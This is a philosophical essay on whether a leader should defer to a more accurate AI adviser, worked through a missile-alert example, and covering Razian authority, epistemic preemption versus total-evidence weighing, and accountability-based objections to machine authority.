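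A further problem is that a better adviser may have no right to enforce its advice. When a child steals from a neighbour, the child has wronged the neighbour, but ordinarily only the parents may punish the child. Himma explains that the child owes obedience to the parents and not to the neighbour, even though the neighbour is right that stealing is wrong. Similarly, an AI system that correctly identified what citizens ought to do would not, for that reason alone, be owed their obedience or be entitled to punish them.

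The law also distinguishes being right from having authority. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which applies Raz's work to law-making with generative AI, authority in law always depends on a power-conferring norm, a rule of a particular legal system that gives someone the power to make binding decisions. If a constitution gives the president the power to mobilise the army, the president's adviser does not acquire that power by being right more often. Himma (2026), in *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right*, likewise traces de facto authority to social facts, such as the existence of norms that authorise someone to direct others.

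Himma's argument is risky for defenders of deference, though, because it also threatens their first premise. If being right gives the adviser no right to rule, it is hard to see how being useful gives the government one. Himma wrote the article to show this. He imagines a country called Coercia, whose officials enact only what reason requires. They believe that their subjects belong to an inferior race, and they ignore everything the subjects tell them. The subjects hate these officials and would overthrow them if they could. In another country, Consentia, the officials are no wiser than anybody else, but the citizens elected them, can remove them and get a real hearing. If satisfying Raz's thesis were enough for legitimacy, Coercia's government would be legitimate, but the thesis gives no grounds for calling Consentia's legitimate. Himma finds both results hard to accept. A dictator who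 bought an excellent adviser and followed it faithfully would become more like the officials of Coercia, and it is hard to believe that this would give the dictator a right to rule.

*The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) answers some of this criticism by arguing that Raz did place substantive limits on what an authority may regulate, "albeit reluctantly and equivocally". The independence condition, for example, could stop even a very wise government from regulating its citizens' sex lives, which is one of Himma's worries. It helps less with Coercia, where the main fault is how the officials treat people, not which matters they regulate. Stephen Darwall makes a related objection, that Raz confuses expertise with political authority, which requires people to be accountable to one another. Peter defends Raz against that charge in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (2019).

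One of two ways to defend deference without giving the adviser authority is to keep Raz's premise and rely on the leader's ability to coordinate people, which a confidential adviser lacks. The adviser's accuracy helps the country only when someone people will obey turns the advice into an order, so the leader meets the test for authority and the adviser does not. But this argument holds only as long as people do not obey the adviser directly.

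The other way is to accept that the leader's right to rule comes from somewhere else, such as an election, and to treat service to citizens as the standard for using that right. Ignoring a better adviser would then be a failure in office, much like leaving an intelligence report unread, but citizens would still have to obey. This gives up the claim that refusing to defer weakens legitimacy but keeps the claim that deference can be a duty. It seems safer because it can be true even if Raz was wrong about what makes governments legitimate.

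Himma's own sketch of authority based on consent leaves room for such a duty. He lists conditions that together would make an authority's directives binding. One is that the authority decide in good faith, and to the best of its ability, what reason requires. A leader who knows that the adviser is better but ignores it out of pride fails this condition. However, Himma presents the list as sufficient but not necessary, so a leader who fails one condition would not automatically lose their authority.

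### Whether the leader has surrendered anything

Even if the adviser has no authority over citizens, it might have some over the leader. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, propose a "minimalist" conception, on which practical authority is simply normative authority about action rather than belief. An adviser that reliably told a leader what to do might meet this thin definition. The leader would then be in charge of the country while being subject to the adviser's authority.

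Owens gives a reason to distinguish advice from command. Raz once described the fundamental point about authority as being that it moves a decision from one person to another. Owens objects that this also happens when people do what a friend asks or a doctor advises, although nobody has commanded or obeyed anyone. On his account, someone who gives a binding command creates a duty just by declaring it, and takes over responsibility for what others do in obeying it.

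The soldier who confiscates the car can therefore send the angry owner to the officer, and has no reason to feel guilty even if the army turns out not to need the car. James is in a different position when his friend Tom asks for help moving house. Loyalty may oblige James to help, but if his family complains that he was away all day, he has to answer for it himself. They may also blame Tom, but James cannot pass the whole complaint to him.

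Advice works in the same way as Tom's request. Owens grants that a patient can have a duty to follow a doctor's advice, perhaps because she owes it to her family to stay healthy or because she promised her insurer. The doctor has not imposed that duty by declaring it, so the patient is not under the doctor's command. This supports the idea that a leader can owe it to the citizens to follow an adviser without becoming the adviser's subject. It also means that the leader has to justify any order based on the advice, though the adviser's verdict may help to justify it. If reservists lose a month's wages to a needless mobilisation, they can complain to their officers, who can pass the complaint up the chain to the leader, but the leader cannot pass it on to the adviser.

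A leader could not avoid responsibility for following the adviser by promising to do so. Owens argues that people who keep a promise remain responsible for what they do in keeping it, even when the promise was a mistake. Otherwise anyone could escape blame for an act by first promising to do it.

Raz came to acknowledge the worry behind this in a 2009 book that Owens quotes. He noted the thought that "only authority involves subjecting our will" to someone else's, and that this is more than not deciding for oneself. If that is right, Raz missed something about commands when he compared authority with advice and technical devices. But the leader's position would then be easier to defend, because a leader who takes advice has not subjected their will to anyone.

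Critics reject Owens's idea that responsibility can move from one person to another. They think that blame depends on what people knew, what motivated them and what they caused, and that no declaration can change those facts. Owens replies that competent people must always answer for what they have done, but that pointing to the person who gave the order can be an adequate answer. He adds that soldiers must still check that an order is within the officer's remit, and that no order excuses an atrocity. If the critics are right, soldiers carry more responsibility than Owens thinks. The leader's position would not change, because taking advice does not shift responsibility.

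A leader who accepts the adviser's verdict on the missiles gives up their own judgement on that question, but keeps the power to command and the responsibility for using it. Owens himself says that people who follow a doctor's advice let the doctor decide, and he thinks the growth of knowledge and the division of labour are making this surrender of judgement more common. The citizens have lost something if they were entitled to the leader's own judgement, but not if they were entitled only to good decisions from someone accountable for those decisions.

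It is somewhat awkward to hold leaders responsible for an adviser's verdicts when they could not have reached or checked those verdicts themselves. They can fairly be held responsible for choosing the adviser, for the questions they let it settle, for the reasons it left out and for the order they finally gave. But this assumes that they could have refused the verdict. If they could not, they would be responsible for little beyond accepting the arrangement.

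## Whether the adviser's verdict should replace the leader's reasons or be weighed with them

A leader who accepts that the missiles are on exercise still has the reasons that first made them suspect an attack. Perhaps fuel trucks are parked beside the launchers, or the rival's president sounded evasive on the phone. Philosophers disagree about what should happen to such reasons once a better judge has given a verdict. Preemptionists hold that the verdict should replace the leader's own reasons. On the total evidence view, the verdict is one more piece of evidence, usually a very strong one, and the leader should weigh it with the rest.

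The choice affects how confident the leader ends up. The remaining chance of an attack is 10% if the leader's suspicion counts for nothing, and 21% if it counts as evidence. A leader who would accept a 10% risk might well refuse a 21% one.

### Replacing one's own judgement

Preemptionism about belief owes most to the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who adapted Raz's theory of practical authority. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) summarises her main principles. Under her preemption thesis, an authority's belief is a reason to believe the same thing, and it replaces a person's other reasons on the question. Under her counterpart of Raz's normal justification thesis, someone's belief has authority for people who conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by adopting it than by working the matter out themselves.

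Zagzebski argues that anyone who reflects on their own mind is committed to believing some things on authority. People have to trust their own faculties, since they can check them only by using them. To be consistent, they must also extend some trust to others, whose faculties are much like theirs, and they will find that some of these people are better placed to get at the truth. She therefore sees believing on authority as part of governing oneself, just as Raz thought that following a good guide was compatible with self-reliance.

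Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, supports preemption by looking at how people criticise one another. Someone who tells a friend to take a scientist's word for something cannot then blame the friend for failing to weigh all the evidence, as they could if they had merely given the friend a piece of good evidence. Keren finds the same pattern in trust generally, since parents who install hidden cameras as a precaution do not really trust the babysitter. He holds that an authority's word, unlike that of someone who is merely trustworthy, makes it irresponsible for others to go by their own weighing of the evidence. This explains well what believing on authority involves, but it does not show that anyone ought to do it.

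Zagzebski borrows Raz's track-record argument to argue that an expert's judgement should replace your own. Suppose an expert is right about shares more often than you are, and you know nothing else relevant about either of you. If you form your own opinion and give the expert's some extra weight, the expert's will override yours in some cases. Your error rate will fall to the expert's in those cases, but it will stay as high as before wherever you still contradict the expert. You will do as well as the expert only if you let the expert's judgement replace yours entirely.

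The missile example supports this. A leader who always followed the adviser would be right 90 times in 100. One who kept their own view in a random half of the 34 cases where the two disagreed would be right only 80 times.

Keren accepts preemption but rejects this argument for it. He points out that a shareholder can only sell or not sell, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. A leader who suspended judgement whenever the leader and the adviser disagreed would end up with three false beliefs per 100 cases instead of ten, but would lose 27 true ones. On these figures, that is worthwhile only if a false belief is about four times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that people will do best if they copy it in this as well. But an adviser cannot take the leader's disagreement into account if it has no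 information about it. Zagzebski also grants that the result depends on how much people value truth compared with avoiding error.

Keren adds in a footnote that, even for practical decisions, the track-record argument assumes that one kind of mistake is no worse than the other. This point is more important for the missiles. The assumption may be roughly true of selling shares, but a missed attack and a false alarm have very different consequences. So the argument shows that the leader should not conclude "attack" when the adviser concludes "exercise", but not that the leader should be as confident as the adviser.

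Keren also denies that being better than someone is enough to be an authority for them. He imagines Al, who is hopeless at some subject, and Sue, a student who is slightly less hopeless. Al would make fewer mistakes by copying Sue, but he would still have no good grounds for what he believed. An epistemic authority can only pass on good reasons it already has, whereas a legislature can create a new duty, such as driving on the left. On this view, a leader needs grounds for thinking that the adviser's verdict rests on good reasons, and an adviser that was right 55% of the time would not be much use even to a leader who was right 52% of the time. *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) goes further, arguing that epistemic authority differs so much from political authority that Raz's arguments cannot be extended to it.

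### How a verdict could defeat the leader's own evidence

Raz's idea of exclusion may also not make sense for beliefs. Raz thought it did, and McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes a 2009 passage in which Raz says that people benefit from expert advice only if they let it preempt their own assessment of the evidence. But Raz's exclusionary reasons are reasons for an action, namely refraining from acting on some other reason. McMyler finds nothing like this for belief, because reasons for belief bear on whether something is true, and "refrain from believing this on that basis" is not something that could be true. He tentatively concludes that if preemptive reasons for belief must be second-order reasons, there are none.

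In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann offer an account that does not need them. They rely on the familiar idea of an undercutting defeater, information that makes evidence useless without pointing to the opposite conclusion. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you can no longer go by how it looks, though the wall may still be red. In their view, learning what an authority believes typically undercuts laypeople's own evidence in this way. It gives them good reason to think that the authority has evaluated that evidence better than they have, so they should no longer rely on it directly to answer the question.

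Suppose the leader sees the fuel trucks and infers that an attack is coming. The adviser has the same pictures, but it has learned from thousands of earlier movements that fuel trucks turn up at exercises too, and it concludes that this is an exercise. Its verdict already takes the trucks into account, and does so more accurately than the leader's inference, so they are no longer a reason for the leader to doubt it. The leader may still use them for other purposes, such as deciding where to point the next satellite.

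This account covers only evidence that the adviser has evaluated, because an adviser cannot have evaluated evidence better than the leader without evaluating it. It does not cover a telephone call that the adviser never heard about. Constantin and Grundmann call their view a limited version of preemptionism. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends their argument as part of a similarly restricted view, on which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

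### The case for weighing everything

Critics of preemptionism often use the example of a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. The patient obviously should not do it. But if the doctor's verdict has replaced all the patient's own reasons on the matter, it is hard to see how the patient could recognise the advice as absurd. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who presses this objection, concludes that even expert testimony is always just one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest.

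Preemptionists can reply that absurd advice is evidence about the adviser. The patient may have been 99% sure that the doctor was competent, but was surely even more certain that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. The sensible response is to stop treating the doctor as an authority on this question. Thomas Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* argues for a stricter rule: laypeople should not reject an expert's judgement just because it is outrageous, since some outrageous judgements are true. They need a further reason, such as the disagreement of other experts. For example, an adviser's report that half the rival's missiles were inflatable would sound ridiculous, but it could be true, because armies do use inflatable decoys.

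The first of these replies concedes part of the total evidence view. If patients may use their opinion of the pills to decide whether to trust the doctor, then their own evidence still affects what they believe. Preemptionists have to explain why that evidence may have this effect when it is overwhelming but not when it is modest. Their best answer is probably that nobody needs medical training to see that 4,000 pills is too many, whereas the leader's hunch about the trucks is the kind of judgement that the adviser makes better than the leader does.

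Lackey also worries about people in bad communities. Someone brought up to trust corrupt leaders may have a few doubts, and under preemptionism, it seems they should set aside the very doubts that could get them out. Zagzebski requires people to judge conscientiously whom to trust, and thinks communities are obliged to listen to outside criticism. That helps less if the community has also shaped what its members find trustworthy. The total evidence view has trouble here too, since such communities usually control the evidence, but it at least lets members give their doubts some weight.

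Other critics focus on what people lose when they set their reasons aside. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls Zagzebski's view "Hobbesian" and argues that it works especially badly when the person and the authority already agree. Someone who has worked out the right answer for good reasons, and then learns that an expert accepts it, would have to replace those reasons with the mere fact that the expert agrees. Jäger thinks people should give their own reasons due weight among those for and against a belief.

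Dormandy (2017) argues in *Epistemic Authority* that people who have good reasons for a belief but base it on something else lose some of their justification for holding it. An example is a juror who has heard strong evidence of guilt but convicts because of the defendant's tattoos. On her alternative, the proper-basing view, people base their belief on as many of their good reasons as they can, including the authority's opinion.

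A preemptionist can answer, with Keren, that the leader's belief has grounds because the authority's good reasons now support it. This seems right about justification, but a leader needs more than a justified belief. They may have to explain an order to parliament or notice that the situation has changed, and it helps with both to understand why the movement looked like an exercise. This gives the leader a reason to keep thinking about the trucks, which preemptionism allows, but not to change their confidence because of them.

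Zagzebski reports that Trent Dougherty, another defender of weighing the evidence, doubts that people can preempt at all, and she agrees that the psychology needs closer study. Even if leaders can't shake off a suspicion, they could still act on the adviser's probability instead of their own, which would be enough for most purposes.

### What each view implies about the missiles

On the total evidence view, the leader ends up at the 79% worked out earlier. An exercise that only the adviser recognises has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.135, and an attack that only the leader recognises has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.035, so

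P(exercise | adviser concludes "exercise", leader concludes "attack") = 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.035) ≈ 79%

Preemption leaves out the leader's conclusion, so the figure is the adviser's 90%.

Both figures favour "exercise", but it does not follow that the leader should stand down. Suppose standing down requires 85% confidence, which is the right threshold if a missed attack is about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The leader who weighs raises the alert, and the leader who preempts does not. The following table shows how these policies would do over 100 movements, half of them exercises, alongside a policy of always raising the alert:

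| Policy | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the adviser | 5 | 5 |
| Stand down only if adviser and leader both conclude "exercise" | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| Raise the alert every time | 0 | 50 |

If each false alarm does one unit of harm and each missed attack does 5.7, following the adviser does about 33 units of harm, and standing down only when the leader and adviser agree does about 27. The leader who weighs the adviser's verdict with her own reasons therefore does less harm, despite making twice as many mistakes. The track-record argument misses this because it is based on the number of mistakes, not their severity.

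In cases of disagreement, the two views imply different actions whenever a missed attack is between roughly four and nine times as bad as a false alarm. Under both views, the leader should stand down if a missed attack is less bad than that and raise the alert if it is worse.

The two approaches also differ when adviser and leader agree. The adviser and leader are right in 63 of the 66 cases in which they reach the same conclusion, so a leader who also thought "exercise" should be about 95% confident, not 90%. The adviser's 90% is an average over agreements and disagreements, and a leader who preempts ignores which kind of case this is. This is a numerical version of Jäger's complaint about agreement. In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz similarly argue that a formal version of preemptionism, developed by Grundmann and colleagues, is false given what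 they regard as reasonable assumptions about reliability.

### When the adviser has already counted the leader's evidence

The 79% figure depends on the adviser's and leader's errors being independent. This would be plausible if they relied on different evidence, but it probably isn't true if the leader is just interpreting the same pictures less skilfully. In that case, the leader's opinion might add nothing to the adviser's.

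Formally, let V be the adviser's verdict and R the leader's own reasons. The verdict screens off the leader's reasons if

P(exercise | V, R) = P(exercise | V)

Once the leader knows the verdict, R makes an exercise neither more nor less likely. When this condition holds, the two views give the same answer, because someone who holds the total evidence view still considers R but finds that it adds no evidence beyond the verdict.

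The condition holds if the adviser has already taken R fully into account. Suppose the adviser has R as well as its own data, D, and reports the probability of an exercise given both:

q = P(exercise | D, R)

Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate, and that q is 90%. Now consider all the situations in which the leader has reasons R and the adviser, knowing R, reports 90%. In 90% of them the movement is an exercise, because that is what the adviser's figure means. Therefore

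P(exercise | q = 90%, R) = 90%

A leader who lowered this figure because of R would be counting R twice, as Ben did with his money.

This works only if the 90% is the adviser's probability for the present case. An adviser that reports only the more likely answer does not tell the leader whether it is 55% or 99% sure, even if it has considered everything. The leader's own reasons could then help the leader estimate how sure the adviser is, even if the adviser has already counted them. An average record of 90% also leaves the leader without the probability for the present case.

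Nor can the leader tell from the accuracy figures whether the condition holds. An adviser who is right 90% of the time and a leader who is right 70% of the time could disagree in various patterns:

| How their errors are related | Disagreements in 100 cases | Share in which the adviser is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 34 | 79% |
| Verdict screens off the leader's view | 25 | 90% |
| Leader wrong whenever the adviser is | 20 | 100% |

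In the last pattern, the leader's dissent is evidence that the adviser is right. The leader needs a record of past disagreements and how they turned out, which is harder to collect than two accuracy figures. Even 100 comparable cases would include only a few dozen disagreements, too few to distinguish 79% from 90% with much confidence.

Without such a record, it helps to assess the leader's reasons separately rather than ask whether to trust the leader's opinion as a whole. The leader should not count the fuel trucks again, because the adviser has seen them and understands them better, but should count the telephone call, which the adviser doesn't know about. Much of the dispute between preemptionists and their critics disappears once they consider one piece of evidence at a time. In practice, though, leaders may not know what the adviser has seen, or which of their own reasons made them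 suspicious.

### Formal models of deference

Formal epistemologists, who represent beliefs as probabilities, have developed models for such cases. The simplest is complete deference, in which people adopt whatever probability the expert has. In Adam Elga's model, people who know something the expert does not should treat the expert as a "guru" and adopt the probability the expert would have if given that extra evidence.

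Suppose the rival's president is three times as likely to sound evasive before an attack as before an exercise, and that this is independent of everything the adviser has seen. The adviser's 90% means odds of nine to one in favour of an exercise, which the call reduces to three to one, or 75%. But the "three times" is the leader's own estimate, and the leader is supposed to be the weaker judge. The leader would do better to tell the adviser about the call and ask it again, if secrecy and time allow.

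Another model, developed by Bokros, deals with doubts about the adviser itself. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, cites it in support of the total evidence view. Let t be the leader's probability that the adviser really is the better judge of this question. If the leader has no evidence that the adviser lacks, then

new probability = t × adviser's probability + (1 − t) × leader's own probability

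Before hearing from the adviser, the leader thought there was a 30% chance of an exercise. If the leader is 90% sure that the adviser is the better judge, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, just short of the 85% needed to stand down. The leader would have to be about 92% sure of the adviser to reach that threshold. Complete deference is the special case in which the leader is 100% sure. Hardly anyone should be that certain of an adviser, so the total evidence view is strictly correct in nearly all real cases. When the leader is very sure of the adviser, though, the leader's own opinion makes almost no difference.

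Good experts may also be uncertain whether they deserve deference. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such experts "modest" and shows that the most popular principles of complete deference become inconsistent when applied to them. A common repair is too weak, because people can count as deferring to someone they regard as an anti-expert. In the paper's own account, deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision using that person's opinions instead of one's own. Dorst and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate.

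This allows someone to defer without copying the expert's exact figures. Suppose a cautious adviser is right 90% of the time when it reports an 80% chance of an exercise, and also when it reports an 80% chance of an attack. A leader who was undecided beforehand would rather act on the adviser's figures than on their own opinion, whatever was at stake. But if the leader knew about the adviser's caution, they would be 90% confident after hearing "80%".

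The word "any" makes the test demanding. If errors are independent, the adviser in the missile example fails it. Suppose standing down requires 85% confidence. A leader who suspects an attack should then expect to do better by acting on their own opinion and raising the alert than by acting on the adviser's 90%. If the verdict screens off the leader's reasons, the adviser passes, because the leader should then be exactly 90% confident. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the verdict should replace the leader's reasons or be weighed with them, but it shows that small differences in confidence matter only for some decisions.

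### Lange's rules for deferring to AI

Lange rejects what he calls "AI Preemptionism", the view that when an AI system is an epistemic authority, users should let its output replace their own reasons on the question. He thinks some AI systems qualify as epistemic authorities because they are demonstrably more reliable than their users, though whether a machine can hold authority at all is a separate dispute. He sees the view's attraction, since some specialised systems do not get tired, lack many human biases, and can improve much faster than a human expert. But he thinks the usual objections to preemptionism become stronger when the authority is an AI.

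One of these objections is that preemptionism encourages uncritical deference. Human experts sometimes overlook things that a non-expert knows. Lange argues that when an AI system has an excellent record and its workings are opaque, users may take the screening-off condition for granted by assuming that the system has accounted for their reasons. He also argues that AI makes it harder to escape a bad community, because AI systems can shape what people see, and they lack the hesitation and visible slips that often reveal a failing human expert. Finally, a doctor who adopts an opaque system's diagnosis gives up their own medical reasoning without getting any other reasoning to replace it.

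These objections mostly concern how people are likely to misuse preemptionism. A user who wrongly assumes that the AI has seen their evidence is also mistaken by Constantin and Grundmann's standards. Some objections also apply less to language models, which can express doubt and explain a verdict at length, although a fluent explanation may not reflect how the system reached it. Still, a government has good reason not to adopt a rule that is easy to misuse and whose misuse is hard to notice.

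Lange proposes that users treat an AI authority's output as a contributory reason, to be integrated with their own. More specifically, they should withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated. An adviser tested on land-based missiles might be asked about submarines.
- **Signs of unreliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a run of mistakes about movements at night.
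- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, as an allied intelligence agency might.
- **New evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the telephone call.

He writes that the user "otherwise" defers, but this may not differ from preemption. Suppose none of the four situations applies, and the leader interprets the satellite pictures differently from the adviser. If deferring means adopting the adviser's 90%, the leader's interpretation has no effect on the result, as preemptionists recommend. If it means giving the adviser's verdict a lot of weight and ending up nearer 79%, the rule fits Lange's definition of total evidence deference but leaves the weight unspecified. His text supports both readings. He says that users should by default "strongly defer" to such a system, and also that they should integrate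 its output with their own reasoning.

Preemptionists could accept all four exceptions. An adviser outside its domain, or one that keeps making mistakes, may not be an authority on the question. When two authorities conflict, the leader has no single verdict to adopt. When there is new evidence, the adviser has not evaluated it better than the leader has. On the first reading, then, Lange's rule is very close to a limited preemptionism like Constantin and Grundmann's.

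The remaining difference is about what users do the rest of the time. Lange wants them to keep looking for exceptions. He thinks this will help experts keep their skills, and that it gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who usually defer stay alert enough to do this.

The exception for new evidence is the hardest to apply. It requires only that the adviser plausibly did not consider the leader's reasons, and in a crisis a leader who dislikes the verdict can nearly always think of something the adviser might have missed. The exception has to be strict enough to keep the leader from overruling the adviser whenever they disagree, but still cover the telephone call. A leader could narrow it by asking whether the adviser had access to the particular fact, and whether that fact would probably have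 changed its verdict.

Lange concedes that few current AI systems would easily meet his standard for an epistemic authority. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to detect the four situations. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close when they have undergone rigorous clinical validation.

### A habit of following

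Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, suggests a third approach, on which people follow an authority by habit. He is writing about obedience to law, but his argument bears on advisers too. Raz holds that authority varies from person to person and from matter to matter, that people must be able to know how far it extends, and that within those limits it excludes some of their own reasons. Quigley thinks these claims conflict. People often discover that an authority is wrong in a particular case because of some detail they happen to know, which he calls "accidental expertise". They cannot identify such cases in advance, only by thinking about the case at hand, and exclusion was meant to rule out acting on that kind of thinking.

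Quigley gives the example of a government that sensibly restricts travel between districts during a pandemic. A resident has a sick relative a few streets away, in another district, who is not getting proper care. The resident is not an epidemiologist and does not object to the policy, but knows something about their own situation that the government could not take into account when it set the boundary. In another example, the US public health agency, the CDC, told the public early in the COVID-19 pandemic that masks would not help most people, while also wanting to save masks for medical staff. Ordinary people could see the inconsistency without knowing any virology.

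Raz allowed people to depart from a directive when it was clearly mistaken, as when a sum of whole numbers comes out as a fraction. Quigley replies that many errors are neither obvious nor completely hidden. They make a case suspicious, and the sensible response is to investigate. He also challenges the track-record argument's assumption that no other relevant information is available, since people usually think an authority has erred in a particular case because they have such information. People who worry about their own bias can require more confidence before they disobey, such as 75% instead of 51%.

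Quigley uses "habit" to mean a disposition that people can train, that normally works automatically, and that gives way when something unusual catches their attention. Commuters take the same route every day without thinking about it, until they see roadworks. Once they stop to think, they may consider any reason. Quigley argues that this saves most of the effort that exclusion was supposed to save, without requiring anyone to ignore what they have already noticed.

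This seems a sensible way to handle routine cases when an adviser assesses hundreds of missile movements a year. The leader's staff could follow its verdicts without much thought and look closely only when something was odd, such as a verdict that reversed overnight. This approach is less helpful in a crisis, where nearly everything is unusual. The leader then has to decide again how much their own view of the pictures should count, just when they most need to know how far to trust the adviser. Quigley says that people who find they know too little to deliberate should defer, but a leader who is right 70% of the time may not feel that they know too little.

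A habit also depends on the leader or the staff noticing that something is wrong. A rival who understood the adviser could disguise preparations for an attack as an ordinary exercise, and nothing would prompt anyone to check the adviser's verdict. Quigley warns that habits can become too entrenched, and a long run of correct verdicts would entrench this one. A government that relied on such a habit would do well to specify in advance some kinds of verdict that always require a full review, such as any that bear on nuclear forces, however ordinary they look.

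## The view that a machine cannot hold authority

Both sides of the dispute over preemption assume that a reliable enough adviser can be an authority of some kind. Some philosophers deny this because they hold that authority is a relation between people who can call one another to account. On their view, a machine has no authority, however often it is right. This view is easier to defend for practical authority than for epistemic authority, where much depends on whether a source must understand what it reports.

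### A reason of the wrong kind

Stephen Darwall, who accused Raz of confusing expertise with political authority, starts from ordinary demands. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he get off. In doing so, you claim a right to demand this, and you treat him as able to recognise that right and answerable to you if he ignores it. Star and Delmas explain that, for Darwall, authority, valid demands, accountability and the reasons that demands create make sense only in terms of one another. No fact about good results can establish any of them by itself.

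In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall argues that Raz's normal justification thesis gives reasons of the wrong kind for authority. John Stuart Mill may have been right that protecting certain rights makes people better off, and that would be a good reason to protect them. But on Darwall's view it would not show that anyone has those rights. Similarly, you may do better by treating someone's directives as binding, but this does not show that they bind you. Darwall accepts that authorities create preemptive reasons, but he thinks they can do so only because their subjects are accountable for complying.

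An adviser's record is the kind of reason for authority that Darwall rejects. For the adviser to have authority over the leader, the leader would have to be answerable to it, and it is hard to see how anyone could be answerable to a forecasting system. If a government built a system that notified parliament whenever the leader overruled it, the leader might dread those notices but would be answerable to parliament. The system would only supply the information.

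Raz replied that Darwall was explaining when people may demand that others perform duties they already have, while he himself was explaining the power to impose new ones. This does not fully answer the objection, because Darwall also has a counterexample that does not rely on his theory.

### The pension expert and the alarm clock

McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, gives the example of Darwall, who has good reasons to save for his retirement. He would act on them best by following a financial expert's directives, and he has no strong reason to choose for himself. The normal justification thesis then seems to give the expert authority over him. Yet she has no right to his obedience, and Raz himself thinks that anyone who exercises authority appeals to a duty to obey.

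Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority, but denied that his thesis gives her any. His argument also applies to the missiles. Before the adviser reports, it is better placed than the leader to judge whether the movement is an exercise, and the leader can know this. Once it reports an exercise and the leader believes it, the adviser is no longer better placed on that question. The leader would then gain nothing by treating a directive from it as binding rather than acting on what they now believe. The thesis is therefore not met, and the adviser has only epistemic authority. The same happens with each new question.

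McBride finds two principles behind this reply. The first is that an instruction does not satisfy the thesis if it leaves the subject knowing as much about the matter as the authority does. The second, a form of the knowability condition, is that an instruction does not pass on the authority's knowledge unless subjects can know that the authority knows better. An authority does more than share its expertise when it coordinates people or settles a vague boundary. Until the legislature chooses 55 miles an hour, for example, drivers have no exact limit to learn about.

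The reply gives even Raz's followers a reason to deny that an AI adviser has practical authority over a leader. If the adviser's only claim to authority is that it knows more, it loses that claim by sharing what it knows. But the reply also makes the service conception narrower than it first seemed, because a medicines regulator that merely tells people which drugs are dangerous would have no practical authority over them either. McBride adds that, given these principles, the thesis on its own would not even count the financial expert as an epistemic authority, though she obviously is one.

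The reply also assumes that the leader believes the adviser. A leader who cannot stop suspecting an attack still knows less than the adviser does, so neither of McBride's principles stops the thesis from applying. The reply would then imply that an adviser has practical authority only over leaders who distrust it, which would be very strange.

Another of Darwall's examples is harder for Raz, because it does not involve superior knowledge. An alarm clock plays a recording that orders its owner out of bed. The owner already knows that it is time to get up, but is more likely to do so by treating the recording as a binding order. Darwall thinks that the clock clearly has no authority, and that hiring a person to give the order would make no difference. A leader who tends to panic might use an adviser in the same way, resolving to treat its verdicts as binding because the leader knows they will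 be tempting to ignore.

Star and Delmas side with Raz and suggest that even an alarm clock might have practical authority, since its directives reliably help people act on reasons they already have. They think we hesitate to grant people authority over other adults' private interests mainly because we rarely know what is best for someone else. If a teacher knew exactly what was best for an adult student, and the student had good reason to believe this, Star and Delmas would count the teacher as an authority even if no one could blame the student for ignoring her.

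That last qualification makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. Star and Delmas use "authority" to mean something people really ought to follow, while Darwall means something they must also answer to. A machine could have authority in Star and Delmas's sense but, if Darwall is right about accountability, not in his. Neither account supports the idea that a leader who ignored an AI adviser would wrong it.

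### Who is entitled to command

Few people would think that an alarm clock has a right to give orders, but explaining why it lacks one takes some work. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, builds on Raz's account but thinks it grants authority too widely, possibly even to reliable computers and personal trainers. Raz concentrates on when people have good reason to defer, while Adams argues that the person who demands deference also needs a justification. A stranger who tells a smoker in the street to stop may be right about the smoker's health, but the smoker can still reasonably ask what gives the stranger the right to demand it.

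Adams points out that commands place one person above another and require the subject to become vulnerable. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could plan their day around his regular walk without his knowing, and he would not have wronged them by staying at home. If he had demanded that they rely on his walk, he would have owed them some care to keep to it. A commander also demands reliance, often with far more at stake.

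From this Adams derives four conditions, all of which a genuine authority must meet. The table applies them to the missile adviser.

| Condition | What it requires | The missile adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The subject already has a duty weighty enough to defeat their right to decide for themselves | Probably met, since the leader owes citizens a careful decision |
| Precedence | The subject is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the authority than by using their own judgement | Met for the factual question |
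| Acceptance | The authority understands its position and accepts responsibility for its commands | Apparently not met |
| Trustworthiness | The authority is competent enough, and committed enough to the right reasons, given what the subject risks | Competent on the facts, but its commitment is unclear |

Adams illustrates the conditions with two friends who find badly injured hikers far from help. One friend is a doctor, and she may give the other orders during the emergency. But if she were mainly interested in studying hiking injuries, her friend should not defer to her, even though she would still know more medicine. The friend could use what she said as information, while watching for anything that served her research instead of the hikers. A leader would have reason to be similarly cautious about an AI adviser that its developer had trained mainly to please customers.

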